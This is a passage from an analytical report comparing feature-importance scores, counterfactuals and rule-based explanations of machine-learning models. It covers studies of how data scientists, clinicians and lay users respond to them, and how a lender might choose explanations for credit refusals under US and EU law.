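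| Counterfactuals from DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Necessity (α) | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency (β) | 0.50 | 0.11 |

LIME and SHAP score x₁ higher than x₂, while the counterfactual scores are almost tied, probably because they count whether a feature changes and ignore by how much. The counterfactual nearest in straight-line distance lowers x₁ by about 0.106 and x₂ by only 0.024, yet both features count as changed. Mothilal and colleagues attribute such differences to what the methods measure, with counterfactuals closer to necessity and LIME and SHAP closer to sufficiency. That doesn't explain the near tie here, because x₁ is clearly ahead on both necessity and sufficiency.

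The SHAP scores with the median as baseline are also fragile. The median of x₂ is about 0.5, which puts 0.45 + 0.1x₂ right at the threshold. With a median of exactly 0.5, x₁ alone is enough for an output of 1 and gets the whole score. If the median were 0.49, neither feature alone would be enough, and each would score 0.5.

### Results on income and credit data

Mothilal and colleagues used LIME, SHAP, DiCE and the algorithm of Wachter and colleagues to explain 200 predictions on each of three datasets. Adult and LendingClub have eight features each, and German Credit has 20. Mothilal and colleagues asked for one to eight counterfactuals per prediction.

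On German Credit, the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest each had a necessity of at most 50%, and often below 30%. When the algorithms could change only the features outside the top three, they still found counterfactuals almost every time. Locking any one of the top three made no difference, so sufficiency was close to zero. Results on Adult were similar but weaker. Within the top three, higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, except for LIME's second feature on Adult, which was usually education.

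The comparison favours the lower-ranked features because German Credit has 17 of them and the algorithms could change them in any combination. A single feature may also have too few values. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so when the researchers asked for eight different counterfactuals, its necessity could not exceed 1/8. The low sufficiency is also expected, since with 20 features, changing the others can nearly always alter the prediction when one is locked. Even so, the results show how often importance scores would fail as advice.

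On LendingClub, the dominant feature was the loan's grade. The lender gives each loan one of seven grades, based partly on the borrower's credit score. LIME ranked grade first for 98% of the loans, and SHAP did so for 73%. When the researchers asked for a single counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one. The counterfactual methods also gave grade a high score, and all four methods' scores were well correlated.

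The methods diverged most on German Credit. Scores based on DiCE correlated below 0.25 with those from LIME and SHAP, and the correlation sometimes turned negative when DiCE returned more counterfactuals. In 98% of cases, DiCE's top two features were the applicant's number of existing credits and number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. Scores from the algorithm of Wachter and colleagues correlated moderately with those from LIME and SHAP, and less closely with DiCE's. DiCE is designed to return counterfactuals that differ from one another, so it tends to change features that a search for the nearest counterfactual would not.

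A high correlation between average scores can also hide disagreement about individuals. On the Adult dataset, the average scores from LIME and SHAP were strongly correlated, yet LIME consistently ranked sex and marital status higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to rank race and occupation higher.

### A hospital model with 222 features

Mothilal and colleagues expected larger differences on more complex data, and tested this with a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will need admission. Its inputs are 13 triage features recorded on arrival, nine demographic features such as race and insurance status, and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints, such as chest pain. DiCE ranked the triage features highest, LIME the complaints and SHAP the demographic features. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was almost zero.

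The choice of method could therefore decide the outcome of a fairness review. A reviewer who used only LIME would conclude that the model relied mainly on complaints, while one who used DiCE or SHAP would question the role of demographics. Mothilal and colleagues note that demographics can be valid signals in medicine, so the DiCE and SHAP results don't show that the model is unfair.

SHAP's baseline probably explains part of the disagreement. To save computing time, the researchers used each feature's median as the baseline. Most patients have only a few of the 200 complaints, so the median for each complaint is almost certainly "absent". A complaint that the patient doesn't have then equals its baseline, so its Shapley value must be zero. SHAP did give many complaints scores near zero, whereas LIME gave them a wide range of scores. A baseline drawn from real patients might have brought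 the two methods' scores closer together.

Oddly, changing LIME's third-ranked feature in the necessity test produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, a rating the triage nurse assigns. DiCE ranked the index among its top ten features for more than 60% of patients.

### Explaining a score or a decision

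Fernández-Loría and colleagues trace such differences to the distinction between explaining a score and explaining a decision. They show that running SHAP on the decision itself, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", doesn't solve the problem. Their demonstration uses three systems that each output "yes" when the features A₁, A₂ and A₃ are all present. The first makes the same decisions as the system in their earlier example.

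| The system says "yes" if | SHAP scores for A₁, A₂, A₃ | Removals that change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ or A₂ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ and A₂ together |
| A₁ and A₂ are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A₁ alone, or A₂ alone |
| Only A₁, only A₂, or all three are present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Any one of the three |

The systems have identical SHAP scores but respond differently to changes. In the last system, A₃ scores zero even though removing it reverses the decision. This is because adding A₃ raises or lowers the output depending on the order in which features are added, and these effects cancel out.

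The formula for Shapley values explains why the "or" and "and" systems get the same scores. When only two features matter, each feature's score is the average of what it adds on its own, a form of sufficiency, and what the output loses when it is removed from the full input, a form of necessity. In the "or" system, A₁ is sufficient but not necessary, so it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. In the "and" system, it is necessary but not sufficient, so it scores ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. SHAP therefore mixes the two properties and fits less neatly under sufficiency than Mothilal and colleagues suggest.

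The same thing happened when Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a logistic regression on real LendingClub loans to predict default from 12 features. They simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 23%, and removed a feature's influence by replacing its value with the average. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four of the refused loans they examined. But Loan 1 had six counterfactual explanations and Loan 4 had 15, and the only one they shared was that the loan amount was too large.

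The researchers then limited the explanations for Loan 4 to loan amount and income, the two features an applicant might be able to change. SHAP gave each a score of 0.5, and replacing either with its average was enough for approval. If the lender lowered its risk threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would need both changes, but SHAP would still give each feature a score of 0.5.

These counterfactuals depend on the replacement values, just as importance scores depend on the baseline. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also tried replacing each feature with the value expected for an otherwise similar approved applicant. The amount of Loan 1 was $16,122 above the average but only $123 above this expected value, so it no longer explained the refusal. For both loans, the only remaining explanation was that income was about $33,000 too low. The method tests only one replacement value per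 feature, so it doesn't find the smallest change that would lead to approval.

### Necessity and sufficiency in oil and gas exploration

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, ran similar tests on data from more than 200 sites drilled for oil or gas. Experts had scored each site for signs of oil and gas in seismic data. Four models used these scores to predict whether drilling would succeed: a logistic regression, a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a weighted vote of all three.

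Their measures are closer to the probabilities α and β because they don't depend on a search. To measure necessity, they varied one feature at a site and counted how often the prediction changed. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from one site to sites with the opposite prediction and counted how many predictions switched. They reasoned that the feature that LIME or SHAP ranks first should be both the most necessary and the most sufficient.

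For the naive Bayes classifier and the weighted vote, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first under both LIME and SHAP. These two failures are largely the same one, since naive Bayes has five sevenths of the weight in the vote. For the random forest, both methods' rankings agreed with necessity. SHAP's rankings agreed fairly well with sufficiency for all four models. This gives some support to the link that Mothilal and colleagues draw between SHAP and sufficiency. Their own estimates could hardly have revealed it, because nearly every feature scored close to zero.

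The test can make a correct local ranking look wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues took the features that LIME or SHAP ranked first at each site and then looked up their average necessity across all sites. A feature that was decisive at one site but rarely mattered elsewhere would have a low average, even if LIME or SHAP was right to rank it first there.

### Rules beside importance scores

*XALIGN* adds rules to the comparison. It trains a random forest of 200 trees on German Credit and turns every path through the trees into a rule. It then counts how many of the rules for "bad credit risk" use each range of a feature's values. The tool displays these counts on top of the average scores from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME.

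The rules and all three importance methods linked savings below 100 marks to bad credit risk, and they generally agreed about long loans and large ones. The three importance methods also agreed with each other about the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rules showed the opposite effect. All three importance methods linked an overdrawn checking account to higher risk, while the rules showed no clear direction.

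Several importance methods can therefore agree with each other and still conflict with rules from the same model. The conflict may come from counting how often each feature appears in the rules. A split near the top of a tree affects many applicants and one near the bottom may affect very few, but each adds to the count for every rule it appears in. Importance scores instead reflect how far the prediction moves. In a second case study, on weather data, the minimum height of a cloud event appeared in many rules for all three classes but had importance scores close to zero.

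The designers judged agreement by eye and did not calculate how often the explanations conflicted. All three specialists they interviewed said the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction".

### What conversion loses

All three kinds of explanation can be described in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Counterfactuals show a change that was enough to alter the decision, and some rules, such as those from *Anchors*, state conditions that are almost always enough to preserve it. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses necessity and sufficiency to define explanations of single predictions and of whole models. The three kinds are still not interchangeable, because converting one into another discards information.

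Mothilal and colleagues counted how often each feature changes in counterfactuals, which ignores how large the changes are. Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, found this limitation on a loan model dominated by the applicant's credit score. The credit score changed in 76% of counterfactuals, the loan term in 20% and the loan amount in 16%, and SHAP ranked the three features in the same order. When the researchers counted only changes above a chosen size, they found that the credit score changed often but not always by much. A count also depends on which features the algorithm may change. In a second test, on traffic accidents, the researchers did not allow changes to age or sex, so neither could receive a score even if the model relied on it.

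Counts also don't show which features change together. Suppose one applicant could get a loan by changing income and savings, or by changing the loan's amount and length. Another could get one by changing income and amount, or by changing savings and length. Each of the four features changes in half of each applicant's counterfactuals, so the two applicants get identical scores but need different advice.

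Importance scores can differ even when they use the same type of counterfactual. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) used DiCE to generate changes that reversed a prediction and changes that did not, then gave a feature a high score if its values differed between the two groups. These scores shared 46% of their top four features with DiCE's own scores on diabetes records and 35% on heart disease records. The diabetes data have eight features, so two random lists of four would share 50% on average. SHAP and LIME shared 84% on the diabetes records and 69% on the heart disease records.

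Another way to convert a counterfactual into importance scores is to divide the improvement in the model's output among the features that changed. This keeps the size of each feature's effect, but there is no single correct way to divide the joint effect of features that act together, and importance methods also differ on this choice. In a German Credit example in *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), credit history received 0.177 when interactions were split equally and 0.093 under a method based on Shapley values.

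Rules are harder to convert because a rule has no separate score for each feature, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out about *Anchors*. SHAP gives one set of scores per prediction, but a prediction may have several valid rules or counterfactuals, so a conversion has to choose among them or average them. Amgoud and Cooper prove that the counterfactuals they define using sufficiency always exist but can be very numerous, and that the ones based on necessity, which are short, may not exist.

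Some researchers try to capture both properties in a single explanation. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on time series, scores a set of inputs by the probability that keeping only that set preserves the prediction and removing it changes the prediction. Applied to the systems of Fernández-Loría and colleagues, this method would select A₁ and A₂ together for both the "or" system and the "and" system. Like SHAP, it wouldn't distinguish the two systems, so a person who wanted a different decision still wouldn't know whether to change one feature or both.

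Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for a region of inputs that is both necessary and sufficient for a given range of outputs. For approval in the loan model, the only region that meets both conditions exactly is the one the model's formula defines. The income rule meets neither condition, because it excludes the applicant at (3, 5), whom the model approves, and includes anyone at (4, 1), whom the model rejects. For a neural network, an exact region could be as hard to read as the network itself, so a readable region will usually meet at least one of the conditions only approximately.

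## How data scientists and clinicians choose between explanations

When two explanations of a prediction conflict, someone at the bank or hospital has to choose which one to use. Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement among six feature importance methods and asked data scientists how they make that choice. A later study asked clinicians which kind of explanation they prefer. Controlled experiments measure whether an explanation helps people predict a model's output or make better decisions, and the explanations people like best do not always help.

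### What data scientists count as a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and finance companies for half an hour each. All used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often saw the results disagree. The table shows what the data scientists counted as a disagreement.

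| Difference between two explanations | Data scientists who counted it |
|---|---|
| Different top features | 21 (84%) |
| Opposite signs for a top feature | 19 (76%) |
| Different order among the top features | 18 (72%) |
| Different order among features of special interest | 16 (64%) |

One participant saw an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan, and another in which it counted against refusing. The participant would have trusted the model's prediction with the first explanation but not with the second.

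### How they chose between two explanations

In a second study, 13 academics and 12 people from industry each saw five pairs of explanations. The explanations in each pair came from different feature importance methods but were for the same prediction by a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Participants judged how far the two explanations agreed and, unless they saw complete agreement, said which one they would rely on.

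They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. Otherwise they strongly favoured some methods over others. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, but gradient times input in only 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the right methods for data in tables (23%).

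The first and third reasons concern a method's reputation, so they would have led to the same choice whatever the two explanations showed. Choosing by intuition requires reading the explanations, but it favours those that confirm what the reader already believes. A reader who chose this way might have rejected the LIME explanation that showed the newsgroup classifier relied on irrelevant words, because that result was unexpected, though useful. Academics relied on intuition more often than people from industry did (40% against 26%), while people from industry cited theory more often (42% against 25%).

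Some who answered "it depends" wanted to see the feature values or ask an expert. One said the choice depended on whether the question was about a comparison with a baseline or the model's behaviour near the input. Of the answers Krishna and colleagues quote, this one comes closest to the mathematical reasons the methods differ.

The researchers also asked about conflicting explanations at work, which 14 participants had encountered. Seven of these (50%) used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five (36%) had no clear way of deciding, and two (14%) used measures of fidelity.

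These numbers are very small. Krishna and colleagues write that 86% of the participants in their second study used rules of thumb or were unsure, but that percentage covers only the 14 who had met conflicts. It represents 12 people, less than half of the 25 who took part. Even in a random sample, 7 out of 14 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 27% to 73% of all data scientists. This sample was not random, since the researchers recruited in industry through groups that specialise in explainable machine learning, and 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. The study also had no correct answers to check people's choices against, so it shows which methods they trusted but not whether they were right to trust them.

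### What clinicians liked and doubted

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, with between two and 30 years of experience in fields including surgery, oncology and general practice. They showed them all three kinds of explanation, using an invented set of intensive-care patients with five unnamed measurements, X1 to X5. The model predicted that one patient would survive, and the clinicians saw:

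- a SHAP bar chart, in which X5 did the most to lower the predicted risk of death
- a counterfactual patient whom the model expected to die, with X1 lowered from 4 to 2 and X3 raised from 2 to 5
- four weighted rules, of which two predicted survival for this patient, with a total weight of 1.3, and one predicted death, with a weight of 0.7

The clinicians tended to prefer the importance scores, but they saw advantages and drawbacks in each kind.

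| Kind | What they valued | What they doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | Anyone can understand them at a glance | A complex decision may not really be that simple |
| Counterfactuals | They give more insight and show the effect of a change | They take longer to read, describe a different patient, and may not hold in reality |
| Rules | They resemble clinical reasoning and give a concrete basis for a decision | A long list is too complicated to use on the spot |

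One clinician asked why anyone should look at a particular counterfactual when there are endless other possible patients. Brughmans and colleagues' comparison of ten counterfactual algorithms shows that this is a reasonable question. About half of the clinicians also asked, without being prompted, how the developers had trained and tested the model.

The preference for importance scores may partly reflect familiarity, since two clinicians said they already knew this kind of chart. Röber and colleagues suggest importance scores for quick decisions, and rules or counterfactuals for detailed analysis and audits. Their suggestion is plausible, but it is based on the opinions of 11 volunteers who did not use any of the explanations to make decisions.

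The example also contained conflicts that the researchers do not discuss. The patient's X5 value of 7 lowered the risk in the SHAP chart but counted towards death in the only applicable rule that used X5. The rules still predict survival for the counterfactual patient, by 1.3 to 0.7, although the black box predicts death. The rules were a separate readable model and the researchers chose the values arbitrarily, so these conflicts are not errors. The interviews therefore show which format appealed to clinicians, but not how they would deal with conflicting explanations of a real patient.

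### Predicting what a model will do

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how well people could predict a model's output using different explanations. They trained one neural network to classify wines as low or high quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each using six features. One group of participants saw the weights of a linear surrogate for the whole network, which are a global form of importance score. A second group saw a small decision tree, and a third saw one or the other at random. The surrogates agreed with the networks on 90% of the cases in the experiment.

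The 340 participants each predicted a network's output 40 times, then tried 40 times to reverse an output by changing one feature. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others. The table shows the comparisons in which weights and rules clearly differed.

| Task | Success with weights | Success with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the wine network from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
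| Predict the mushroom network with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Reverse the wine network's output | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Neither kind of explanation was better overall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two rows partly to the data, because the features' effects were closer to linear for wine than for mushrooms. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller. Rules were harder to remember than weights. When the tree was hidden, accuracy in the rules group fell from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine and from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms. Accuracy in the weights group did not drop significantly.

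The tree gives exact thresholds for changing its own output, not the network's, which explains the surprising result in the last row. People with the tree tended to make smaller changes, which could cross a threshold in the tree without reversing the network's output. A surrogate that matches a model's output on 90% of cases can therefore still be a poor guide to changing the model's decisions.

Many people also took shortcuts. In a preliminary study with 24 students, some repeated a change they had made earlier. Such repetition accounted for about 43% of the attempts in the rules group, according to a simulation that the researchers fitted to the main results. The results may even overstate how well ordinary users would do, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about how to read the explanations.

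### Better estimates without a better grasp of the model

An explanation can improve people's decisions without helping them predict the model's output. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a random forest. One group received no explanation, and the others received SHAP scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The single counterfactual described one altered version of the house that the model would value at €50,000 less. The interval counterfactual gave a range of values for each feature.

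Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while looking at the model's prediction and the explanation. The table shows how much smaller their errors were than those of the group without explanations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.

| Explanation | Reduction in error, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
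| SHAP scores | 0.10 | 0.163 |
| Single counterfactual | 0.12 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | 0.16 | below 0.05 |

Of the three types of explanation, only the interval version did significantly better than no explanation. But the three types did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that intervals are better than single counterfactuals is weak. Röber and colleagues nevertheless describe the interval version as clearly superior.

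For the next 20 houses, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. None of the explanations made their guesses significantly better, so whatever they gained from the interval counterfactuals in the first part did not measurably help them predict the model's output for new houses.

Finally, participants chose whether to rely on the model or themselves for 30 more houses. Those who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all ten features. When the researchers hid three features, every group relied on the model most of the time. Relying on it was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. The researchers used only one model, so the experiment can't show whether interval counterfactuals would also make people trust a bad one.

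### Noticing when the model is wrong

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. One group decided without the model, and another saw only its prediction, confidence and accuracy. Each of four more groups also saw one type of explanation, either SHAP scores, a rule from Anchors, three counterfactuals from DiCE or three similar applicants. The researchers truthfully said that the model was 83% accurate on its test data, but they deliberately included three wrong predictions among the eight.

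Cau and Spano expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions. The odds of a correct decision were about 40% higher with SHAP (p = 0.035) and about 48% higher with counterfactuals (p = 0.015), but neither result met their threshold of 0.01, which allowed for testing several hypotheses. The baseline appears to be the group that decided alone. If so, these figures combine the effect of the explanation with that of the model's advice.

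A follow-up analysis separated the model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. In it, counterfactuals had an effect of +0.87 on the log-odds of a correct decision, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the model was right. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improve decisions overall but may confuse people when the model is right. But if the analysis used wrong predictions as its reference case, as seems likely from the figures, counterfactuals helped people when the model was wrong (+0.87) and made almost no difference when it was right (+0.03). A lender would want that result, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs to be repeated. Overall, participants still followed the model's wrong predictions 77% of the time.

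Studies that record a decision before and after an explanation can isolate the explanation's effect more cleanly. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, with 179 people, four loan applications and all three kinds of explanation. Two of the four predictions were wrong. The researchers told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate. They report significant effects of both the stated accuracy and the kind of explanation, but each of the six groups had only about 30 people.

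*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compares explanation formats, such as text and bar charts, in cases where a person's first choice differed from the AI's suggestion. People with no experience of AI who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, so the text hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience switched less often and more selectively, 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

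### Preference and performance

Participants in Cau and Spano's experiment rated counterfactuals as significantly harder to understand than SHAP scores, although the counterfactuals may have helped them more. The clinicians and data scientists also preferred importance scores or SHAP, but SHAP led to no statistically reliable improvement in either the loan or the house-price experiment.

The mismatch can also favour counterfactuals. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) gave 127 people a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Another read causal statements, for example that John was over the limit because he drank five units. A third read only the result. All three groups then predicted the app's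 judgements of new drivers without seeing any explanations.

People made more accurate predictions with counterfactuals than with the result alone, but not more accurate than with causal statements. They still found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app for people with diabetes. Users who saw rules felt they understood the app better, but the rules did not help them predict its advice, and they tended to follow that advice even when it was wrong. A designer who chose an explanation by asking users what they liked could therefore end up with one that only increases trust.

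### Showing people explanations that conflict

There is little direct evidence on whether seeing two conflicting explanations makes people more careful or just confuses them. Krishna and colleagues showed people such pairs and asked which explanation they would rely on, but did not measure their decisions. The answers suggest both reactions. Some participants did not know which method to trust. Another proposed accepting what the two explanations agreed on (the effects of race and length of stay in jail) and treating the effect of age as doubtful.

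In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, the mixed group saw weights in some trials and rules in others, but never both at once. They predicted the networks' outputs about as well with an explanation on the screen as without one.

Results are more encouraging for counter-explanations, which give reasons why a prediction might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which they reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, which support the prediction. It proposes showing them only when a user's trust is high, so that they don't also lead people to reject good advice. But conflicting explanations do not necessarily reduce over-reliance. If one method attributes a loan refusal mainly to low income and another to low savings, both still support the refusal, and a loan officer who sees them has no new reason to doubt it.

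## Choosing explanations for a credit-scoring system

A lender that uses one model to decide on loans may have to explain it to refused applicants, to a regulator and to its own validators, the staff who test models independently of the developers. No single explanation serves all three audiences. The lender can first work out what each audience wants to know, then choose a kind of explanation that provides it, and then set the assumptions behind that explanation, such as the baseline or the distance measure. Teams that start from a software package tend to work in the opposite order, because the package's defaults set these assumptions before anyone has considered what the audience wants to know.

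### Matching explanations to audiences

| Audience | Question | Kind of explanation | Assumptions to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | Why did the lender refuse me? | Importance scores for this decision | Baseline, number of reasons |
| Refused applicant | What would have changed the decision? | Counterfactuals | Distance, changeable features |
| Validators | Which features does the model rely on? | Importance scores, for single cases and on average | Value function, background sample |
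| Regulator | What policy does the model apply? | Global rules | Cases used to measure fidelity, rule length |
| Regulator | Does the model treat groups unequally? | Direct tests of the model | Test cases, measure of fairness |

The audiences also differ in how far they can trust the lender to choose explanations for them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a setting cooperative if the people who give and receive an explanation share a goal, and adversarial if their interests conflict. Debugging a model is cooperative, but refusing a loan is adversarial because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the lender would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest. The lender's validators are mostly in a cooperative setting, while applicants and the regulator are in an adversarial one.

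A lender can benefit from disagreement between explanations without falsifying anything. The explanation depends on the method, its settings, the model and the reference data, and the lender can defend many choices of each. On the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals per person for a common type of black-box model. In a toy example with two groups of people, they found that changing the reference data from one group to both moved the SHAP score almost entirely from one feature to the other. They conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial settings.

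That conclusion seems too strong for advice to applicants. A counterfactual that passes a check on the model is correct, whatever the lender's motive for choosing it. But the applicant can't tell from it whether the lender passed over one that was easier to achieve or more embarrassing to the lender.

### Legal requirements

Importance scores fit the US requirements for explaining credit refusals better than counterfactuals do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not describe how a factor counted against the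 applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

Article 15 of the EU's GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's highest court addressed the long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

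According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. If the company regards the information as a trade secret, it must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

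The ruling supports the use of counterfactuals, but a counterfactual alone isn't enough. If a lender tells an applicant that an extra €10,000 of income would have secured the loan, the applicant still doesn't know that the lender also considered savings. A European notice therefore probably needs to list the data used and explain how they affected the decision, as well as give a counterfactual.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), people can also ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems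 that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions.

It is less clear when applicants can start to use Article 86. Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, then postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

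Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed section 1 is titled "Classification of AI Systems as High-Risk", according to the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's online guide. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until that section applies, and an applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III. The wording of Article 86 does not settle this disagreement. In the meantime, applicants can use Article 15 of the GDPR.

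### Reasons for a refusal

The most important assumption behind a list of reasons is the baseline against which the applicant is compared. Regulation B's commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a credit-scoring system, which differ only in their baseline. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who passed narrowly, or below the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results.

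The table shows both methods applied to the refused applicant at (3, 2) in the loan model. The model adds 2 × income to savings and approves at 10 points. This applicant has 8 points, 6 for income and 2 for savings. The first row uses the single approved applicant from the earlier example.

| Baseline | Average points for income | Average points for savings | Applicant's shortfall | Main reason |
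|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approved applicant, (4, 3) | 8 | 3 | Income 2, savings 1 | Income |
| The two who passed narrowly, (3, 5) and (4, 3) | 7 | 4 | Income 1, savings 2 | Savings |
| All six applicants | 6.67 | 3 | Income 0.67, savings 1 | Savings |

Both of the commentary's methods make savings the main reason for the refusal, although comparing the applicant with the single approved applicant made it income. To explain a refusal, it is better to compare the applicant with people who passed narrowly, because this shows what separated the applicant from those who got the loan. A comparison with everyone shows where the applicant was below average, which may have little to do with the refusal.

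These methods suit a scorecard, which gives points for each feature separately. Boosted trees don't, so the nearest equivalent is to compute SHAP values with narrowly approved applicants as the background sample. For a linear model, these values exactly match the shortfalls in the table.

A limit of four reasons can leave out a substantial part of an explanation. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the August 2026 study of a credit-risk model with 17 input columns, the four largest absolute SHAP scores made up 72.3% of the absolute total for an average applicant. For the typical applicant, it took six features to reach 80%.

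That study also found a problem with features that summarise other features. Its model relied heavily on the loan's grade, which already reflects the applicant's past defaults, while the default record itself ranked 16th of 17 features. A notice based on these scores would mention the grade but not the defaults, which could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant. A lender can avoid this by explaining the grade as well, or by treating the grade calculation as part of the model.

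Some lenders may want a language model to turn the scores into prose, and the same study tested this with phi-2, a small model by current standards. The example applicant was a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The credit model put the risk of default at 94%, and the loan amount was by far the largest reason. The language model's text left out the amount and attributed the risk to age, income and the purpose of the loan, all of which had lowered the predicted risk according to the scores.

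One example can't show how often this happens, and a stronger model might do better. But three automatic checks would have caught the errors: whether the text names only features the system supplied, whether it gives each one the right direction, and whether it includes the one with the largest effect. The study recommends using a fixed template instead if any check fails.

### Advice on what to change

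To tell an applicant what would have changed the decision, the lender must choose a distance measure and a list of features that may change. Since proximity, sparsity and plausibility conflict, the lender must also rank them. When the explanation is meant as advice, it makes sense to put feasibility first, because a small change is useless to someone who can't make it. The lender could hold age and past defaults fixed, ask whether the applicant's income can change, and then look for the fewest changes to the remaining features that would have changed the decision.

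The lender can also reduce the effect of the distance measure by offering two or three counterfactuals that change different features, such as the income and savings counterfactuals for the applicant at (3, 2). The lender should run each one through the model that made the decision before sending the notice.

A counterfactual search used to advise applicants works best when it locks features they can't act on, such as sex, but it then can't detect cases where changing an applicant's sex would have reversed a refusal. Validators checking for discrimination therefore need a second search with no features locked, and the lender should keep its results separate from the advice. Validators can also change only the applicant's sex and run the model again, though this misses any effect through features that act as proxies for sex.

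### Checks for validators and the regulator

Validators usually have the model, its training data and time to compare several methods. To find out whether the model uses a feature, they need interventional Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional values if two columns are related by definition.

Credit data often contain columns that can be calculated from others. The August 2026 study used income, loan amount and the loan as a share of income, and any two of these determine the third. An interventional method can combine one applicant's income and loan amount with another's ratio, creating an applicant who could not exist. Treating the three columns as one feature would avoid this, but would hide which of them mattered.

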